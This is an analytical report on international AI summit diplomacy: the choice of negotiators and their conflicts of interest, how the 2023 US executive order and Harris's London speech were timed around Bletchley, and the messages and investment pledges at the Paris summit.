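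Black had that experience, so Bletchley is better evidence for pairing an outsider with a diplomat than for using outsiders alone. Schneider suggested to Clifford that Bletchley had been an easy case, since governments only had to agree that the technology was important, and said he was nervous for whoever had to negotiate actual limits. Clifford thought this was fair, and joked that he had been in government on "easy mode", with a new organisation, money and political backing. Speed and good contacts help a lot when nobody has to give up much, but knowing what else each side wants probably matters more once the talks turn to limits that require countries or companies to give something up.

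De Zoete fits neither category. He was a political adviser in the education department and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the EU. He later founded a company that moved households to cheaper energy deals, and he has invested in more than a hundred start-ups. Yet his job in Downing Street was a civil service position, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* describes him as Britain's "co-lead negotiator ('sherpa')" for the Seoul summit. He had also worked on Bletchley, which gave the British side some of the continuity it had lost when Clifford left. De Zoete left Downing Street in July 2024, when Sunak's party lost the general election.

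### France, India and Switzerland

President Emmanuel Macron chose Anne Bouverot as his special envoy for the Paris summit. She also came from business, having run the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, but she had already worked on AI policy as co-chair of the commission that gave the French government its recommendations on AI in March 2024. France also gave each of the summit's tracks its own envoy, so the work did not depend on one or two people. Martin Tisné, the envoy for public-interest AI, helped to found Current AI, an organisation launched at the summit to fund it, so he could continue his part of the agenda after the summit closed.

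India relied more on people who already held government posts. Abhishek Singh was an additional secretary, a senior civil service rank, at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, and also ran IndiaAI, the government's national AI programme. Ajay Sood, a physicist, was the government's principal scientific adviser. Both attended a closed-door meeting with Carnegie India, the Observer Research Foundation and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The ministry had designated the meeting an official pre-summit event, which let it draw on foreign expertise without hiring anybody. De Zoete, who was out of government by then, also attended and could tell the Indian officials first-hand how Britain had organised its summit.

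Singh helped prepare the summit and also had a national programme to run once it was over, which shows the main attraction of using serving officials. But an official with a programme to promote has a reason to use the summit to showcase it, and may be less neutral between countries than a diplomat without one.

Switzerland has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, a scientist who led an international organisation, CERN, from 2016 to 2025 and has lived in Geneva for more than twenty years. According to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), she has overall direction, while the federal department for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations with the foreign and economic departments. This arrangement could work well or lead to arguments about who is in charge, which was also unsettled in Britain in August 2023.

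Gianotti is unusual in having no company to return to and no ministry's interests to defend, and at CERN she gained long experience of dealing with many governments at once. She also has over ten months to prepare, much longer than Clifford had. But the Swiss government announced the summit's motto and priorities along with her appointment, so her remaining choices are which senior guests to pursue and which initiatives to back.

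### Business interests

Outsiders who know the AI companies well have often made money in the same industry. UKTN (2023) reported that Entrepreneur First had raised £130 million in the year before Clifford's appointment, and he told MPs that his day job was helping people to build technology companies, "primarily in AI". The government's announcement addressed one possible conflict of interest by stating that his summit job would be separate from his role at ARIA, but it did not mention his investments.

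The government was stricter when Clifford became AI Opportunities Adviser to a new prime minister, Keir Starmer, in January 2025. Feryal Clark (2025), a minister in the technology department, said in *Matt Clifford*, an answer to a parliamentary question, that the post was unpaid and that he had declared his interests and agreed safeguards with the department's top civil servant. The published terms barred him from making new investments in AI companies and required him to try to sell his stake in one of them, Faculty. He also had to stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions until ten weeks after he left the post. The register containing these terms also lists his summit post but sets out no conditions for it.

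It is hard to show that any of this affected Bletchley. Clifford defended close scrutiny for the few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and a light touch for small firms that build products on it. That policy suits an investor in start-ups, but it was already the government's policy, and plenty of people without investments supported it. Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, arguing that the very large corporations were the ones that had to open their models to testing. Still, published conditions in 2023 would have made his position easier to defend.

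Critics worried about Clifford's influence more generally. The film director Beeban Kidron opposed his view that AI companies should be able to train their systems on copyrighted work. She said that a government that listens only to those who stand to gain from a policy will hear that it is "a great idea". Kobie also quotes a critic who found it "puzzling" that Clifford could go from running the summit to more or less writing the government's AI strategy.

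The argument resumed in September 2026, when Clifford joined the AI developer Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America (The Stack, *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*). He planned to keep chairing ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee that had questioned him in 2023, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the government (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA two days later, saying he did not want the new job to distract from its work.

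In the official reply, Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, said officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and had agreed in August that Clifford could stay at ARIA if he kept out of decisions that might benefit the company. After Clifford resigned, they tightened the rules for his remaining two months. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald defended these arrangements but asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process.

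None of this concerned the summit, which had ended almost three years earlier, and neither the MPs nor the minister suggested that Clifford had favoured Anthropic there. But it raises a question about summit negotiators, because someone who has negotiated with AI companies for a government learns how governments set their priorities and where they will give way, which is useful to a company that deals with those governments. Liam Byrne, another committee chair, raised a related issue in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), asking whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy roles and major technology companies. McDonald's letter, which replied to Onwurah and not Byrne, discussed managing conflicts of interest while people hold public posts, but not what they do next.

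Appointing only diplomats would not remove the problem, because career officials can take jobs in industry too. But an outsider on a three-month contract is almost certain to return to business, so a host can plan for that by publishing the person's interests and any limits on later work when it appoints them.

### After the sherpa leaves

At the November hearing, Bell asked Clifford whether Black would remain the prime minister's representative for the next summits. Clifford said he believed Black was returning to his fellowship. Bell suggested that, with a summit every six months, it might make sense to fill the role permanently. Clifford replied that this was for the department to decide and that Mian could call him for advice. Mian said Britain's task would be different now that it was no longer the host. He said the department needed more international expertise, including on AI, but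 had "not made decisions about leadership".

Clifford had just told MPs about some of the work he was leaving unfinished. There was "a lot of diplomatic work" to do with China before the Seoul summit. He hoped that more developers would join the testing agreement, but that was "now work for other people". He also acknowledged that the companies could in theory walk away from the agreement the next day. Losing a negotiator weakens a voluntary commitment more than a treaty, which remains binding, because the commitment relies much more on someone remembering exactly what the companies promised and following up with them.

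He was more optimistic himself, telling MPs that ten weeks of dealing with other countries had probably made the department's AI officials the best qualified anywhere on the international side of the subject, and that they were staying. At least one career official, Oliver Jones, fits this description. He worked on Bletchley as a private secretary in Downing Street and later became deputy director for international AI policy, according to the OECD's *Oliver Jones*. An official at that level can keep the files and working contacts, but cannot easily replace a sherpa's direct access to the prime minister, which is why foreign governments and company bosses take the sherpa's calls.

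The people with that access have changed often. De Zoete left in July 2024, and Clifford took up his adviser post in January 2025. Clifford gave it up at the end of that July for family reasons, according to UKTN's *Matt Clifford to step back as Prime Minister's AI advisor* (2025), five months before the end date in the official register. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, replaced him in August 2025, according to 10 Downing Street's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). De Zoete returned to the technology department in March 2026 in a part-time job expected to include representing Britain in international forums. By the autumn he was a director of the AI Security Institute.

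Britain has kept more of its experience than Bell had reason to fear, because a small group of people keeps coming back, even under a different party. This arrangement is fragile because it works only while they want to return and ministers want them. A host that wants an outsider could instead appoint a permanent deputy from the civil service, who would attend every negotiation and still be in the department when the companies' promises came due.

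## How the United States and Britain timed their announcements in autumn 2023

In the last weeks before the Bletchley summit, Clifford's team was in touch with the White House every day. White House officials were also finishing an executive order on AI, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. On the summit's first afternoon, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London, about 50 miles from the delegates, and presented new American policies, including an AI safety institute. Sunak had announced a British institute the week before.

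Some people in London thought the Americans were trying to upstage the summit, but officials in both governments said they had worked together on the announcements. The order of events fits either account, so the useful evidence is what officials knew in advance and what they told reporters about their aims.

### The calendar

| Date in 2023 | Who | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Britain, United States | Sunak visits Washington and seeks Biden's backing for a summit in the autumn |
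| June | United States | Harris asks White House staff for a timeline for an executive order, according to a White House official |
| 21 July | United States | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, which is also developing an executive order |
| 10 August | Britain | Sunak appoints Clifford and Black; the summit still has no exact date |
| 18 October | China | President Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative |
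| 26 October | Britain | Sunak announces an AI safety institute |
| 26 October | United States | Biden and his aides finalise the order; Harris's office announces her trip |
| 26 October | United Nations | Secretary-General António Guterres launches an advisory body on AI |
| 29 October | United States | An official previews the order on a call with reporters |
| 30 October | United States | Biden signs the order |
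| 30 October | G7 | Members publish a code of conduct for AI developers |
| 1 November | Britain | The Bletchley summit opens |
| 1 November | United States | Harris, in London, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, at Bletchley, announce an American AI safety institute |
| 2 November | Britain, United States | Harris attends the summit's second day |

Sunak reached Washington on 6 June with plans for a global AI watchdog and an AI summit in London that autumn, according to the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*. He sought Biden's backing for the summit, and Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) later treated this as a sign that Britain was the junior partner. Sunak had little choice, since most of the developers he wanted to discuss were American. At the White House he announced that he and Biden had "agreed to work together on AI safety",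 according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

The United States was separately seeking safety commitments from AI companies. Biden and Harris asked the heads of the leading companies for them at the White House in May, and on 21 July the White House announced that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed, according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023). Ben Buchanan, whom Biden had made his special adviser on AI in June, later said in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* that the companies had promised to have their models independently tested before release, both for security threats and for social harms such as bias, and to publish reports on the tests. By the time of the summit, fifteen companies had made commitments.

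The White House had also consulted 20 other governments about these commitments. The list, in the copy of the White House fact sheet held as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, includes the other six G7 countries and all four countries that have hosted AI summits since (Britain, South Korea, France and India). China is not on it. In a subheading of the same fact sheet, which the website News Photos Features reprinted, the administration mentioned that it was developing an executive order. The British government could therefore have known from late July that an order was coming, and the White House had known about the summit since June.

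On 18 October, Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, to which Britain had invited his government. The initiative called for all countries to have an equal right to develop AI, opposed excluding countries on ideological grounds and supported talks on a governing body under the UN. It gave China a published position before its officials went to Bletchley, where the other governments would be discussing a text that Britain had drafted.

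Even more happened on Thursday 26 October. Sunak gave a speech warning that, in an extreme and unlikely case, humanity could lose control of AI completely, and announced an institute to test new types of AI. He gave few details about how it would work or whether companies would be legally required to submit their models. Guterres launched the UN advisory body that Clifford's team later thought too slow to write the summit's scientific report. In Washington, Biden went through the final text of his order, and Harris's press secretary announced her trip to Britain. Probably nobody planned all four together. Everybody with AI news that autumn knew when the summit was, and the Thursday before was one of the last good days to release it before the summit began.

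The G7 code came out on the same day as the American order. Japan had led the talks on the code, known as the Hiroshima Process. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan said that the United States had released the code "in close partnership with the Japanese government" and that it built heavily on the July commitments. The seven governments could agree on it fairly quickly because the other six had already discussed much of that material with the White House before July.

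### What the order did

The Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, published Biden's 36-page *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on the day the summit opened. The order's strongest provision used the Defense Production Act, a law that presidents use to direct industry in emergencies, to make leading developers share their safety test results with the government.

Most of the rest of the order assigned work to federal agencies. The Commerce Department had to produce guidance on labelling AI-generated content, and its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to write standards for testing AI. Other sections covered privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and workers. Agencies had between 90 and 365 days for each task, with the earliest deadlines on safety and security, according to *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien,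 2023).

At the signing, Biden made the order sound stronger than it was. In the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2023), he promised to make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used". That would amount to a licensing system, which the order did not create. Buchanan was more modest on the Washington AI Network's podcast, saying that the order made sure companies carried out safety tests and reported them but "doesn't limit what they can develop". As GZERO Media's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder* pointed out that November, an executive order also gives agencies no powers that Congress has not already given them. The next president can withdraw the instructions too, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

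### How the White House prepared its announcements

Biden wanted to act on AI before Sunak had proposed a summit. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) traces the executive order to the arrival of ChatGPT and to a demonstration that Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, gave Biden on a laptop in the Oval Office in March 2023. In June, Biden asked Barack Obama for help. Obama then joined discussions with Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, and his deputy, Bruce Reed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House’s*. Zients and Reed had the authority to hurry departments. Buchanan, who worked in the chief of staff's office, told CSIS that when Zients cares about something, "the government does move much faster".

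Officials first had to settle on a date. An executive order has no natural deadline, and departments can keep asking for changes, so tying it to an event gives staff a reason to stop revising. The summit was one such event, once Britain had set the date. Another was Biden's meeting with a bipartisan group of four senators on 31 October to press for legislation, which he could begin by pointing to the order he had signed the day before. The G7 code was also nearly ready.

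Officials then had to clear the text with other agencies. Drafts of executive orders normally go to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects comments from the departments concerned, and to the Justice Department, whose lawyers check that the president has the power to do what the draft proposes. The AI order assigned work to so many departments that clearing it must have taken much of the summer and autumn. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings, including two where the Cabinet discussed AI and two where the president's council of science advisers focused on it. The final review on 26 October was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week when Biden was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas and the election of a new speaker of the House.

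Meanwhile, officials briefed other governments about the company commitments in the July consultations and about the code in the G7 talks. A British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had also shared their plans for an institute with Britain months before announcing it. This sort of briefing gives allies time to prepare a friendly response. On the day of the order, Karen Pierce, the British ambassador in Washington, said that the new measures made "an important contribution to our shared international agenda on AI safety", according to ITPro Today.

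Biden, Raimondo and Harris divided the public appearances between them. Biden signed the order in the East Room in front of about 200 guests from the AI world and did not go to Britain. Raimondo spoke at Bletchley on the first day. Harris gave the main speech in London and went to Bletchley on the second day. Buchanan and Reed, who had done much of the policy work, stayed in the background, although Reed told the Associated Press how "impressed and alarmed" Biden had been by AI.

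The embassy was a practical choice for Harris because Britain controlled the programme at Bletchley, and her two sessions there on day two were mostly closed to reporters. Bloomberg reported that she gave the speech away from the conference to get more press attention. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, counted around 250 guests, including former prime minister Theresa May, and described a screen with the words "Artificial Intelligence: In Service of Public Interest". The White House streamed the 15-minute speech live.

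*Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023) listed Harris's London speech and the summit as separate events on separate days. Harris (2023) also told guests in her opening remarks that she would take part in Sunak's summit the next day. But people soon treated the two as one event. Fortune (2024) wrote that she had brought the executive order to "a global AI summit", and quoted the London speech. In January 2025, Harris (2025) recalled in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* that she had laid out her vision while representing the United States at a summit "in London". The timing gave her both the summit's prestige and an audience of her own, which may have been intended.

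The last step was to brief reporters. The White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023) shows how it had done this in May. Reporters joined an evening call with an official they could not name, and they already had a fact sheet that they could not publish until 5 a.m. the next day. This lets journalists write their stories with the details in hand, and it lets the White House choose when many stories appear at once. The call about the order took place on Sunday 29 October. The Associated Press story was online shortly after 6 a.m. on Monday, more than eight hours before Biden spoke.

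The vice president's office sent out extracts of Harris's speech in advance, then a page of notes on what she wanted to achieve. Later the same day it circulated links to articles about the speech, as the American Presidency Project's *ICYMI* shows.

The announcements in the White House fact sheet for 1 November were at very different stages. OMB published a full draft of rules for the government's own use of AI, which it must have written before Biden signed the order on Monday. Ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. Thirty-one countries had joined an American declaration on military AI. (Harris put the number at 30 in her speech, so one probably joined too late for the text.) Other items were still plans. The White House said it would hold an online contest to build tools against AI-generated scam calls, and that the State Department "intends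 to work" with a coalition of 38 countries on a pledge about governments' use of AI. Officials seem to have gathered everything that was ready and then added what they could.

### Harris's request for a finished order

The best evidence that the trip affected the order is Politico's 1 November report on the speech, by Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt, reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024). Harris's aides often remarked that she "doesn't like to come empty handed" on trips. Multiple officials told the reporters that she had pushed the administration to make sure she would have announcements to make and a finished order to show. One White House official said that in June she asked colleagues for a timeline and how they would get the order done "as fast as possible".

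This is good evidence, but it is weaker than it first looks, because the officials were anonymous, came from Harris's own side, and spoke on a day when her staff wanted her to get the credit. The date of the conversation is also a little odd. According to the official, Harris said in June that the administration had already announced it was working on an order, but the White House fact sheet that mentioned one came out on 21 July. The official may have merged two conversations. Harris also could not have been asking staff in June to finish before 1 November, because Britain was then only talking about "this autumn". The June request shows that she wanted the order quickly, but she must have started wanting it ready for Bletchley later, when there was a trip to plan.

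Other sources support the link between the order and the trip without mentioning her pressure. The week before the summit, Newsday's *Harris will attend an AI summit at a UK estate* (2023) reported that she would go to Britain shortly after Biden issued the order. At the signing, Harris said that domestic measures would "serve as a model for international action" and that she was leaving for the summit the next day. Biden added that she would show in Britain how America was "setting the standard". Buchanan later told CSIS that the motto of the administration's international work on AI was "lead with substance", and arriving with a signed order is a clear example of this.

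Boak and O'Brien, who interviewed Reed, describe Biden's impatience and quote Zients recalling that Biden told his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace." They mention Harris only as planning to attend the summit. The two accounts are compatible, because a president who wants something done quickly still leaves his staff free to choose between late October and late November, and a vice president due at the summit can help decide that. She probably did more to keep the order from slipping past the summit than to speed up the drafting.

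### The case that the Americans upstaged the summit

Even before Harris spoke, some in Sunak's Conservative Party suggested that Washington was trying to overshadow him. MacAskill reported for Reuters that day that the timing had "raised eyebrows" among them. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing "insensitive", because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead. GZERO Media agreed that Biden had drawn some attention away from Sunak. Gray was ruder about both governments in the Spectator, writing that Sunak wanted to make Britain a hub of AI regulation "because those who can't innovate, regulate", while Washington made the decisions.

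The disagreement was about substance as well as publicity. Sunak had centred the summit on extreme risks. Harris accepted that these were serious but argued that governments also had to deal with "the full spectrum of AI risk", including existing harms. When a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his health plan, she asked, is that not "existential" for him? Her office told reporters in written notes that many voices wanted governments to focus overwhelmingly on catastrophic threats, and that she was using her time in Britain to argue for including other risks. This was almost certainly a criticism of the summit's agenda, made while the summit was meeting.

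Vice President Kamala Harris's aides told Politico that she intended to present the American approach as a blueprint for every country, including Britain. "You're picking up what we're putting down," one White House official said. The notes for reporters also said she would "re-assert US global leadership on AI". These remarks are somewhat credible because the aides could easily have said something more polite about an ally. But they also had American readers in mind and an interest in making a 15-minute speech sound like a show of strength.

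Some of the criticism was about what each government could do. In the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety*, Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur and author, said that the order covered both current and long-term risks and had some "teeth", whereas the summit had narrowed its focus and had no clear authority. In the same report, Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House noted that the Americans had mentioned the summit under the heading "advancing American leadership abroad", which he thought showed that the United States knew it was the big player. On that view, better timing could not have solved Sunak's problem. An American order would have drawn attention away from Bletchley in any week of that autumn, because it applied to the companies that everyone there wanted to discuss.

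### The case that the two governments coordinated

Sunak rejected the criticism. Asked on a Politico podcast whether the Americans had upstaged him, he said, "I think actually the opposite," and that he was pleased they had "taken this moment" for the speech and the order. He told Harris at Downing Street that her speech had been "incredibly significant" (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting with Prime Minister*). A source in his office told reporters, "It's all part of it," according to LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI*. The next day, Harris said Sunak had "shown great leadership" in bringing everyone together (Green, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*).

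These statements are very weak evidence. A prime minister embarrassed by his most important guest would have said the same things, since complaining would have made the embarrassment worse.

The British official who spoke to Bloomberg said that the United States had told Britain "months ago" that it planned an institute, and that the announcement was timed to coincide with the summit. An American official added that the administration had worked very closely with Britain on both the summit and the American policy announcements. Both officials were anonymous and wanted to play down a row. But Clifford's team had also been in regular contact with the Commerce Department, which would house the American institute, so it would be surprising if the institute had never come up.

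If the official was right, Sunak already knew about the American plan when he promised "the world's first AI safety institute" on 26 October, six days before the Americans announced theirs. Buchanan said on the podcast that the American institute "came out of the executive order", which fits the official's account if American officials were planning the institute while they drafted the order. The official did not say whether Britain had seen Harris's speech or knew that she would use it to question the summit's focus.

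Two other facts suggest coordination and do not depend on anonymous officials. Britain is a member of the G7, so the code of conduct could not have come out on 30 October without its agreement. Britain is also one of the 31 countries that the White House listed as having joined the military declaration, so Harris's package included a text the British government had signed. Britain is therefore unlikely to have been surprised by all of that week's announcements.

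Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told reporters that Sunak had chosen extreme risks for the summit so that it would not duplicate work in other forums such as the G7. On this account, the announcements were complementary, because the summit covered dangers that nobody else was covering while the G7 and national governments dealt with the rest. Sunak's own plans were also broader than his critics acknowledged. When he announced the British institute, he said it would study "all the risks", starting with social harms like bias and misinformation, according to GZERO Media's *Everybody wants to regulate AI*. Harris, however, wanted the definition of AI safety to include both kinds of risk wherever governments discussed it, which leaves less room for a summit that specialises in one.

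### Which account fits better

Much of the evidence fits both accounts equally well. The Americans would have signed the order before Sunak's summit, sent the vice president and announced an institute like his whether they wanted to help him or outshine him. Harris's embassy speech is only slightly better evidence that they wanted to outshine him. She could have given it the day before the summit, but visiting leaders often give their own speeches, and she could hardly have presented a whole national policy in a shared session at Bletchley.

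The guest list is another ambiguous case. Harris's office helped ensure that Britain invited civil society leaders, according to an anonymous source familiar with the matter cited in the ITPro Today article. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the AI researcher Deb Raji and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, were expected to attend. Harris's office was cooperating with Britain by helping to fill its seats, but it was also getting people into the room who were likely to share Harris's view of the risks.

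The evidence that distinguishes the two accounts suggests that each is partly right. The two governments coordinated their schedules. Britain had probably known about the institute for months, had agreed to the G7 code and had time to prepare a welcome for the order. But the governments also competed over the message, as Harris's own staff said. A few days later, Axios (2023) described leaders who wanted to move in unison "even as they unveil competing measures to do so". Raimondo had told the summit that countries had to find global solutions together, but "we will compete as nations."

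Britain also benefited from the arrangement. Sunak needed the Americans at Bletchley, and a signed order and a second institute allowed him to say that other governments were joining an effort he had started. "That was what we wanted to achieve at this summit," he told reporters about the promise of cooperation between the two institutes. But the timing also invited a comparison that could hurt Britain even without any hostility from American officials. The British government had no plans for AI legislation in the next session of Parliament, while the American government had just used emergency powers to get information from the same companies.

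### What the summit's date explains

The date of the summit is a good explanation for when the order appeared. The text was close to ready by October, and Biden signed it on Monday 30 October, the day before the vice president was due to fly to the summit. No other event that week required the order. The meeting with senators could have gone ahead without it, and the G7 code did not depend on it. Biden would probably have signed an order on AI that autumn or winter even without the summit, because his staff had been working on it since at least July and he kept telling them to hurry, so the summit most likely moved the signing by weeks.

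The summit does little to explain what the order said. The order's safety tests grew out of commitments that companies made in July, before Britain had published any objectives for the summit. Its sections on housing, health care and criminal justice followed the administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a non-binding document published before ChatGPT came out. Labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House hard to include their concerns. The rules on labelling AI-generated content came partly from Biden himself, who had seen fake images of himself and his dog and worried about criminals cloning people's voices to cheat their relatives. Very little of this was on Sunak's agenda. If the summit had shaped the order, the text would probably have been shorter and mostly about frontier AI.

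The date could still have affected the content in two ways. First, officials working to a deadline sometimes drop a provision that departments cannot agree on, or replace it with a report, and the order asked for a great many reports. No official has described such a trade in this case. Second, the American institute closely resembled the British one, and officials from the two governments had been talking for months, so either could have borrowed the idea from the other. If the British official was right, the American plan was older than Sunak's announcement and so was not a hurried reply to his speech, but that does not show which government had the idea first.

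Even a change of a few weeks in the signing date had practical effects, because the order's deadlines ran from that day. Buchanan's staff, for example, had to finish a memorandum on AI and national security by 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order was signed on 30 October 2023. If Harris's trip brought the signing forward by a month, it made every agency's deadlines under the order a month earlier too.

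## National messages at the Paris and New Delhi summits

In 2023, Vice President Harris presented American policy at an embassy, away from the delegates at Bletchley. In Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, leaders presented national policy from the summit stage, and many also announced investments or made sales pitches.

### Vance's speech in Paris

JD Vance had been vice president of the United States for three weeks when he spoke in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the audience that his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety, a word he associated with the first summit's title. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, a transcript published by Roll Call, then made four main points:

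1. American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States wanted to be the partner of choice for countries and businesses that use AI. The Trump administration would make sure that companies built the most powerful systems in the United States, with chips designed and made there.
2. "Excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. His examples were European: the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content on online platforms, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.
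3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for censorship. He recalled image generators that had shown George Washington as black.
4. AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them. American workers would have "a seat at the table" in the administration's major policy decisions.

Vance argued against regulation on the grounds that compliance costs hurt small firms most, and said some had blocked European users altogether to avoid the GDPR. Large companies can afford to comply, he argued, so they gain from rules that hold back their rivals. He concluded that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the company.

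The question is fair, and the GDPR is a reasonable example of a law that burdens small firms. The argument is weaker against the safety measures governments had discussed at Bletchley, which applied to the few companies that could afford to train the largest models. A rule can also be worth having even if a company supports it for selfish reasons.

Vance's main audience was European governments. He asked "our European friends, in particular" to be more optimistic, and said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported that he warned regulation could "cripple" the industry, though the transcript has "kill". He probably meant his points about workers and censorship for Americans.

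He also warned countries against buying Chinese technology, without naming China. He mentioned cheap, subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment from authoritarian regimes, and said that partnering with such a regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

In two softer passages of his Paris speech, Vance said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window" and called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it. He therefore did not reject all international rules, even though the United States declined to sign the summit's statement.

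### What the Europeans and the Chinese said

President Emmanuel Macron had addressed investors and entrepreneurs at the Grand Palais the evening before. The official text, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), is mostly about why they should invest in France. He cited the country's engineers, its 35 sites ready for data centres and its plentiful nuclear electricity, and adapted Trump's oil slogan, "drill, baby, drill", to "plug, baby, plug". He promised to approve data centres as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame. He told the investors that they had to choose Europe and France for AI, and that "this is exactly what this summit is about." He left questions such as "smart regulation" and the public interest for the heads of government's meeting the next day.

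Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke immediately after Vance, according to Fortune (2025). She was speaking mainly to European industry and to people who thought Europe had already lost the AI race to the United States and China. In the Commission's text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (von der Leyen, 2025), she said that the race was "far from over" and that Europe should concentrate on using AI in industry, cooperation between countries and open-source models. She defended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones. She may have planned that passage before she heard Vance, since the text was prepared, though it sounds like an answer to him.

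She said prematurely that the EU had "set up a record of 12 AI factories", which are centres that give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), published the same day, says that the Commission had announced seven and would "soon announce the next five".

China's message got much less attention in the Western press. The Associated Press report *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (Dayton Daily News, 2025) mentioned it only briefly, in connection with open-source AI. China was probably addressing countries that cannot afford to build advanced models and do not want to depend on American companies for them. The message was consistent with the initiative Xi Jinping had announced before Bletchley.

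The Los Angeles Times described a widening "three-way rift" over AI, but the Americans and Europeans were closer on regulation than this suggests. The night before Vance spoke, Macron had promised to simplify European rules and bring them into line with the rest of the world, and von der Leyen also promised to cut red tape. They disagreed more about whose companies should benefit. Vance wanted other countries to use American AI, whereas Macron urged European companies to "buy European".

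### The money announced in Paris

The announcements came over three days, and some of the money was older than that.

| When announced | Funder | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Amazon | More than €1.2 billion, part of a €6 billion plan to 2031 | Private, announced before |
| Before 9 February 2025 | MGX, an investment fund in the United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | Foreign fund, announced before |
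| 9 February | Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | €20 billion over five years | Private pledge |
| By 10 February | Fluidstack, a cloud computing company | €10 billion for a first phase | Private, under a memorandum with the French government |
| By 10 February | Digital Realty, a data centre owner | Up to €6 billion | Private pledge |
| By 10 February | Apollo, an American investment firm | $5 billion at first | Private pledge |
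| 10 February | Investors in the EU AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion over five years | Private, "earmarked" |
| 11 February | EU, through InvestAI | €50 billion | Public and private, starting with existing EU programmes |
| 11 February | Current AI | €400 million | Governments, philanthropies and companies |

All but the last three belong to the French total of €109 billion. Macron called this "private" investment that investors were confirming at the summit. "Confirming" was a careful word, because some of the investment was not new. Stargardter's list of the pledges for Reuters included money that Amazon had promised nine months earlier at Choose France, the government's investment summit. The Edge Singapore described the Emirati investment as "previously announced" when Macron mentioned it on television on 9 February. Bloomberg's *Macron's G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and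 Data Centers* (2026) reports that Macron had personally negotiated the Emirati pledge with the president of the Emirates, so calling it "private" was also a stretch.

The €109 billion total was also less exact than it looked, because the Emirati pledge alone could vary by €20 billion, nearly a fifth of the total. The Emirati, Brookfield and Fluidstack pledges together accounted for between €60 billion and €80 billion, so the total depended heavily on three investors.

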